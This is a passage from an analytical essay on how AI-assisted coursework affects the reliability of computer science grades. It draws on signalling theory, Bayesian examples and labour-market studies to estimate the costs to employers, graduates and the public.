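Research on assessment design is not much more advanced. Of the 27 design sources in Ansari's review, 15 are conceptual and only 5 are empirical studies. There is more research on AI and learning in general, but it is inconclusive. Mahmoud describes a 2026 meta-analysis by Boolzen and colleagues of studies in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. AI improved learning on average, but the results varied enormously. After a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, the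 evidence favoured no overall effect.

*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* concludes that interviews and a flipped classroom appear to limit the harm from AI, but its keystroke records and student survey cannot show whether students can write a program unaided. The workshop report describes a systems programming course with 700 students that introduced an open-ended final project, which staff graded from a written explanation and a short video. About half the class met or exceeded expectations, but more students than before failed the in-person tests. Their instructor thought they had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning when they weren't". This is one teacher's account, with no published figures.

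A department could get much better evidence by randomly assigning students to CS1 with or without AI, then having them all write programs in the same supervised exam. CS1-LLM had 556 students in one term. If marks varied as much as they did on Chicago's Python final, a trial of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 points out of 100. The department could then follow both groups into CS2.

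## What unreliable grades cost employers, graduates and the public

A trial that followed students into CS2 would take at least a year, but employers have to choose among this summer's graduates now. If they hire someone who got an A by having a chatbot do the coursework, they may pay a salary for work that person can't do, and a better programmer may miss out on the job. The size of the loss depends partly on why employers valued the grade.

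### Building skills and revealing them

Economists have two main explanations for why people with better credentials earn more. In the human capital account, which Gary Becker set out in 1964 and Jacob Mincer extended, education makes people more productive and employers pay for that productivity. In the signalling account, people differ in ability before they enrol, and education lets the more able show it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explained how employers could sensibly pay more for a credential even if the course behind it taught nothing useful.

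Both accounts predict that educated workers will be more productive and better paid, so many economists thought that data could not separate them. Autor's MIT lecture notes, *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, describe a study by Tyler, Murnane and Willett that separated them using the GED, a certificate for Americans who left high school without a diploma. A test taker who scored 40–44 got the certificate in Texas but not in New York, which had a higher pass mark. After allowing for other differences between states, the study found that white test takers with these scores earned about 20% more after five years if they had the certificate. Their test scores were the same, so the certificate itself must have influenced employers. Because the study compared people with equal skill, it did not test whether school also teaches skills.

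Graded coding coursework probably serves two purposes. Students learn by writing the weekly programs, and the grade shows who learned. When AI does the work, students may learn less, and the grade may become a less reliable measure of what they learned.

| | Human capital | Signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Student's skill | Lower, if the student skipped the practice | Unchanged |
| Employers' main problem | Graduates can do less | Good and bad graduates look alike |
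| Who loses pay | Students who skipped the practice | Strong students, who no longer stand out |
| Remedy | More practice | A reliable test, even after graduation |

There is some evidence of lost skill. In one study of 26,811 Chinese school pupils, homework scores rose by 18% with AI while exam scores fell by 20% (Rogelberg, 2026, *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*).

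### Why a signal has to cost weak students more

In Spence's example, a weak worker produces 1 unit of value for an employer and a strong worker produces 2. Getting *y* units of education costs a weak student *y* and a strong student *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer can't tell who is strong, so it pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

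A weak student who meets the education requirement, *y*\*, ends up with 2 − *y*\*, which is worse than the basic wage of 1 if *y*\* is above 1. A strong student who meets it ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is better than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though the education in this example teaches nobody anything.

This works only because education costs strong students less. If AI cuts a weak student's cost to a fraction *k* of what it was and leaves a strong student's cost unchanged, weak students stay out only if *y*\* is above 1/*k*.

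| *k* | Requirement must exceed | Cost to a strong student at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or less | No requirement works | – |

At first, universities can keep grades informative by demanding more, but honest strong students then have to do extra work. Once weak students can earn the grade with no more effort than strong ones, either everyone gets it or nobody does, and employers have to pay everyone the average wage. If strong workers would otherwise earn 2 and weak ones 1, and 40% of students are weak, the average is 1.6, so strong workers lose 0.4 and weak ones gain 0.6.

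This is good news in the model, which assumes that courses teach nothing and that it makes no difference which worker gets which job. The strong students lose 0.4 in wages but no longer spend at least 0.5 on proving themselves, and total output stays the same. Autor notes more generally that if education is only a signal, society is better off when nobody gets it. Neither of the model's assumptions is plausible for programming, where a company needs one of the strong workers to maintain its payment system.

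### What an employer can infer from an A

Real grades have never separated students perfectly by competence, so an employer can only estimate the chance that a graduate with an A is competent. Bayes' rule gives that chance, just as it gives the chance that a program flagged by a detector was written by AI.

Suppose 60% of graduates are competent. At first, 70% of the competent graduates and 20% of the rest get As. Then AI makes As easier to get, and the rates rise to 80% and 60%. These numbers are invented. For 1,000 graduates, they give the following results.

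| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Competent graduates with an A | 420 | 480 |
| Other graduates with an A | 80 | 240 |
| Chance that a graduate with an A is competent | 84% | 67% |
| Chance that a graduate without an A is competent | 36% | 43% |

An employer who hires only graduates with As used to need 119 hires to get 100 competent programmers and now needs 150. An A now improves the odds only slightly, since 60% of all graduates are competent.

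An employer who still insists on an A rejects all 120 competent graduates without one, while considering 240 people who can't program. Some of the rejected graduates may have refused to use AI.

In this example the share of competent graduates stays at 60%, so the whole loss comes from grades being a weaker signal. If AI also kept some students from learning and the share fell to 50%, the chance that a graduate with an A was competent would drop further, to 57%.

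In the example, the share of As rises from 50% to 72%, which is probably a larger increase than has happened so far. Chirikov's Texas estimates imply about three extra As per hundred students in a course of average exposure.

An employer can also give its own test. If 90% of competent graduates and 20% of the others pass it, 432 competent graduates and 48 others will have both an A and a pass. Of these, 90% are competent, a higher share than with the old A alone. But the employer has to test 720 people to find them, and it wrongly rejects 48 competent ones. It also has to supervise the test, because applicants could use a chatbot to pass a take-home one.

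### Lenient grades and later earnings

The closest measurement of how inflated grades harm students comes from American high schools. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) studied maths and English teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland. It measured how far each teacher's grades exceeded what students' test scores and earlier records would predict. It then compared what happened to similar students whose teachers graded more or less generously, allowing for how good the teachers were at raising test scores.

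In Los Angeles, students whose teachers graded one standard deviation more generously for a year scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower on the next year's tests. In Maryland, students with such teachers were 0.6 percentage points less likely to enrol in college the year after they were due to finish school. Over the first six years after that date, they earned about $56 to $145 less per year.

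Denning and colleagues estimate that each year of teaching by such a teacher reduces students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872, or roughly $2,300 for each of about 92 students. They extrapolated this figure by applying a percentage loss from the first six years to a whole career.

Not all leniency was harmful. Teachers who were lenient specifically about who passed reduced the number of students who repeated a year and increased the number who graduated. Those students may have earned slightly more at first, but the gain faded. Denning and colleagues suggest that employers value the diploma until they find out what the worker can do. If so, an undeserved diploma misleads employers and benefits the graduate only temporarily.

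The main effect probably came from reduced effort, because students tend to study less when they can get an A with less work. AI tempts programming students in the same way, so I would expect it to cause harm too, but the dollar figures do not apply to AI. The harm could be greater, because students of a lenient teacher still have to do the homework, while a student with a chatbot may do none of it. But a programmer who skipped the practice in CS1 may catch up in CS2 or at work. Denning and colleagues are also unsure whether college grading policies would have the same effects.

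They do cite one study from higher education, by Insler and colleagues at the US Naval Academy. The academy assigns students to instructors at random, so weaker students could not have chosen the easy graders. Students of instructors who gave higher grades tended to do worse in follow-on courses. This resembles the step from CS1 to CS2, though the high grades at the academy came from generous marking, not AI.

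### Job applications written by AI

The best evidence on the other kind of loss, in which employers can no longer tell people apart, is about job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small projects and programmers bid for them. Their data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application contains a price and a short written proposal.

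The researchers had a language model score how well each proposal fitted the job, for example whether the programmer had understood the task or pasted in standard text. Before ChatGPT, programmers who spent longer on a proposal usually wrote a better-fitting one, and a score one standard deviation higher improved their chances of getting the job as much as lowering their price by $25.67. In the later period, from March 2024, the same improvement was worth a price cut of $14.85. Scores were also more spread out by then, so the value of one extra point on the 18-point scale fell more steeply, from about $9 to about $3.

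Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the link between time and quality reversed, so those that took longer scored lower. The score also no longer predicted whether the programmer would finish the job successfully.

Galdin and Silbert then used the data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which written proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired programmers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are model estimates, not observed changes in hiring. Average wages fell by 5%, partly because the stronger programmers tended to charge more and lost out to cheaper rivals. Employers were hardly worse off, since lower wages made up for weaker hires.

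Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what employers on the same site did after it introduced the AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which reflects past jobs on the site and is harder to fake, rose by 22%. The researchers found no change in total hiring or wages, but they warn that this shift towards reputation may favour established workers over newcomers.

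Cowgill and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on hiring and start-up investing for *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. Overall, AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%, according to Columbia Business School. But it improved screening accuracy for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, whose weak English may have been hiding their expertise.

These results support the basic logic of Spence's model for programmers, but hiring on degree grades differs from hiring on proposals in two important ways. Programmers on Freelancer.com typically spent under two minutes on an application, and AI can do all of it. A course grade takes months to earn and usually includes some supervised exams, so it should lose less of its information. Employers on the site also knew little else about applicants, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible details such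 as reputation and country explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. A company hiring a graduate for several years can look at internships, hold interviews and set a test, so an unreliable grade should mislead it less.

### What employers use besides grades

Many employers had stopped screening graduates by grades before AI could do the coursework. The US National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) asks its members and other employers each year whether they screen graduates by grade point average. In 2019, 73.3% did. NACE (2022) reported that the share had fallen to 43.5% by spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so AI cannot have caused the decline.

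The share then dropped to 37% in 2023 and has since returned to 42%, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. The article links the rise to companies that want a quick way to narrow down huge numbers of applicants. But the rise could also be chance. NACE's 2025 survey included just 64 employers that screened by grades, which suggests a sample of about 170, and a five-point change between samples that small means little.

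Some employers that use grade cut-offs have raised them. Few job adverts on Handshake, a careers website for students, specify a minimum grade average, but nearly a quarter of those that do now set it at 3.5 or higher, up from 9% in 2020. Raising the cut-off makes sense if everyone's grades have risen equally. But if AI has raised only some students' grades, a higher cut-off excludes more of the honest students and keeps those who got top marks by using a chatbot.

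Many employers say they assess skills directly. In NACE's *Employer Use of Skills-Based Hiring Practices Grows*, 70% of employers reported using skills-based hiring, up from 65% a year earlier. Of those who did, 87% used it in interviews and 65% in screening. For a programming job, this could mean a coding test or a conversation about code, but the figures cover all kinds of jobs and don't show how good the assessments are. The two rounds of oral exams at Bar-Ilan suggested that a single short interview is an unreliable measure.

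Employers also give a lot of weight to experience. Among those that ignore grades, 79% consider internships in their industry and 74% consider internships with their own organisation, according to the University of Oregon's *2026 Job Market Trends Every Student Should Know* (2025). When two candidates are otherwise equal, an internship is the most influential factor, while a grade average of 3.0 or more ranks below general work experience, leadership positions and extracurricular activities, according to PennWest's *Internship Experience Often the Deciding Factor Between Equal Candidates* (2026).

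Grades can still matter, because students need to get the internship first. To Vima mentions that Barclays and Morgan Stanley set minimum grades for some internships. The grade for an AI-written project in the second year could therefore help a student get an internship, which could then help them get a job with an employer that never looks at grades.

A probation period gives an employer the most direct evidence of competence, but it is expensive. In the invented example, the employer who needed 100 competent programmers hired 19 unsuitable people before AI and 50 after. If it takes three months to identify and replace each of them, the extra 31 cost 93 months of salary, or nearly eight years' pay for one person. The people who are replaced also lose three months and have to explain a failed job to the next employer.

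### Who gains when companies do the testing

A fair, supervised coding test helps anyone whose transcript doesn't show their ability. This includes a competent student who got a B without AI while classmates got As with it, a student wrongly accused of cheating, and a good programmer from a university recruiters have never heard of.

Other replacements for grades, such as internships and recommendations, are less fair. Students who have to take paid work outside computing, or who know nobody in the industry, will find it harder to get internships. Employers that distrust transcripts also have more reason to trust recommendations from current employees, which students without connections are less likely to have. These are reasonable inferences rather than measured effects of unreliable coding grades. The closest measured effect is the shift to reputation scores on Freelancer.com, which could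 similarly hurt newcomers. Columbia Business School adds that evaluators may fall back on gender, race or the name of the university as false signs of competence.

Testing by employers also shifts the burden from universities to applicants. Irene Chang, who graduated in engineering from Georgia Tech in May 2026, told NPR about sending about 450 applications and having 19 interviews without getting an offer (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*, 2026). If each employer had set an hour-long test, Chang would have spent about 450 hours on them, or about 11 weeks of full-time work. Someone with a job or small children could not do that. A supervised university exam, which costs about $2 at Illinois's testing centre, produces one result that every employer can use.

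Chang's difficulty doesn't show that employers have stopped trusting grades. Unemployment is higher among recent American graduates than among all workers, but economists disagree about whether AI has contributed. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) describes a study that found no AI-driven cut in entry-level hiring, contrary to earlier research from Stanford. Weak signals also seem to affect who gets hired more than how many people are hired. When Galdin and Silbert simulated hiring with written proposals that carried no information, the hiring rate per job fell by only 1.5%.

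### Faulty and insecure software

The public would be harmed if graduates who can't program produced worse software. For example, an AI system might write a login page that builds a database query by inserting whatever the user types. The page works for every ordinary name, so it passes its tests, but an attacker can type part of a database command and read other people's records. Someone who never learned to read such code may approve it, even though this is an old mistake that a competent programmer recognises.

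In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who had worked with AI trailed the others most on questions about finding errors. This makes the concern plausible, but the trial tested people with a quiz on an unfamiliar Python library and did not measure security faults in finished products. For a misleading grade to lead to such a fault, an employer has to hire someone because of it, give that person responsibility for checking code, and fail to catch the mistake in some other way. None of the studies described here follows students through all these steps.

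Most companies have a second person review code, which limits the damage. Suppose an AI system's code contains 100 faults. If a junior programmer finds 50 and a senior reviewer finds 80% of the rest, 10 reach users. If the junior finds only 20, the reviewer is left with 80, and 16 reach users. That is still a small number, but it is 60% higher, and it would rise further if the extra work made the reviewer less careful. A company could avoid this by having the senior programmer do more of the checking, but that would take more staff time.

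Employers would probably notice if new graduates were much less capable. NACE (2026) reports that employers still give graduates a passing grade for job readiness, which is some evidence against a general collapse in ability. However, the survey had 185 respondents from all industries, so it could easily miss a problem among programmers.

### When AI also does the job

Perhaps unreliable grades don't matter much if graduates will have the same AI system at work. An employer wants working software, and someone who could pass CS1 only with a chatbot may be able to produce it with one, just as someone who can't do long division can still be a good accountant.

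This objection is right that the cost of a misleading grade depends on how much difference unaided skill makes on the job. In the invented example, an employer who hires 100 people with As hires about 17 more unsuitable people than before. If each is worth $40,000 a year less than a competent hire, the employer loses about $680,000 a year. If AI halves that difference, the loss falls to about $340,000, and if AI does the whole job equally well for everyone, it falls to zero. But if AI helps competent programmers more than others, the difference grows, and a misleading grade costs more than it used to.

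In a study of job applications, Cui and colleagues found that AI improved the letters of weaker writers most, which narrowed the gap between them and stronger writers. However, stronger writers spent more time editing the AI drafts. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about two thirds of the average offer rate for letters written with AI. But workers may have chosen to spend longer editing letters for jobs they were likely to get anyway. If coding is similar, AI makes it easier to produce an acceptable first version, but skill still matters in checking it.

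Coding agents now do much of that checking, so the value of unaided skill could keep falling. Employers would then need to know who can direct and correct an agent, but a course where everyone gets full marks by using a chatbot doesn't measure that either. Chirikov told the Wall Street Journal that an A may now show that a student has a better AI model or uses it more skilfully. Employers would be interested only in the skill, and they can't tell from the grade which of the two it reflects.

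Chirikov also describes how the problem could reinforce itself. If students let AI do the tasks it does best, they graduate weakest in those tasks, which gives employers another reason to automate them. This can happen without anyone being deceived. The entry-level programming jobs that CS1 prepares students for would become scarcer, even for students who learned the material.

### Adding up the costs

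The available numbers cover parts of the problem, mostly in other settings.

| Cost | Nearest measurement | What is inferred for coding grades |
|---|---|---|
| Lower earnings from learning less | $56–145 a year, after lenient high-school grading | That AI-earned grades have a similar effect |
| Employers less able to identify good programmers | Value of a better proposal fell from $25.67 to $14.85 | That transcripts lose information too, though probably less |
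| Harm to newcomers | Reputation mattered 22% more for callbacks | That graduates without internships or connections lose out |
| Extra testing and failed hires | None here | The whole amount |
| Faulty software | None here | The whole amount |

None of these studies estimates the total cost of unreliable coding grades, and adding up the rows would not produce one, because when a weak graduate gets a job that a strong one deserved, the strong graduate's lost salary is the weak graduate's gain. Society loses only the difference in what they would have produced, plus whatever everyone spends trying to tell them apart. The total loss can therefore be small even when the programmer who didn't get the job loses a lot. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, large changes in who got hired reduced the combined gains of workers and employers by only 1%.
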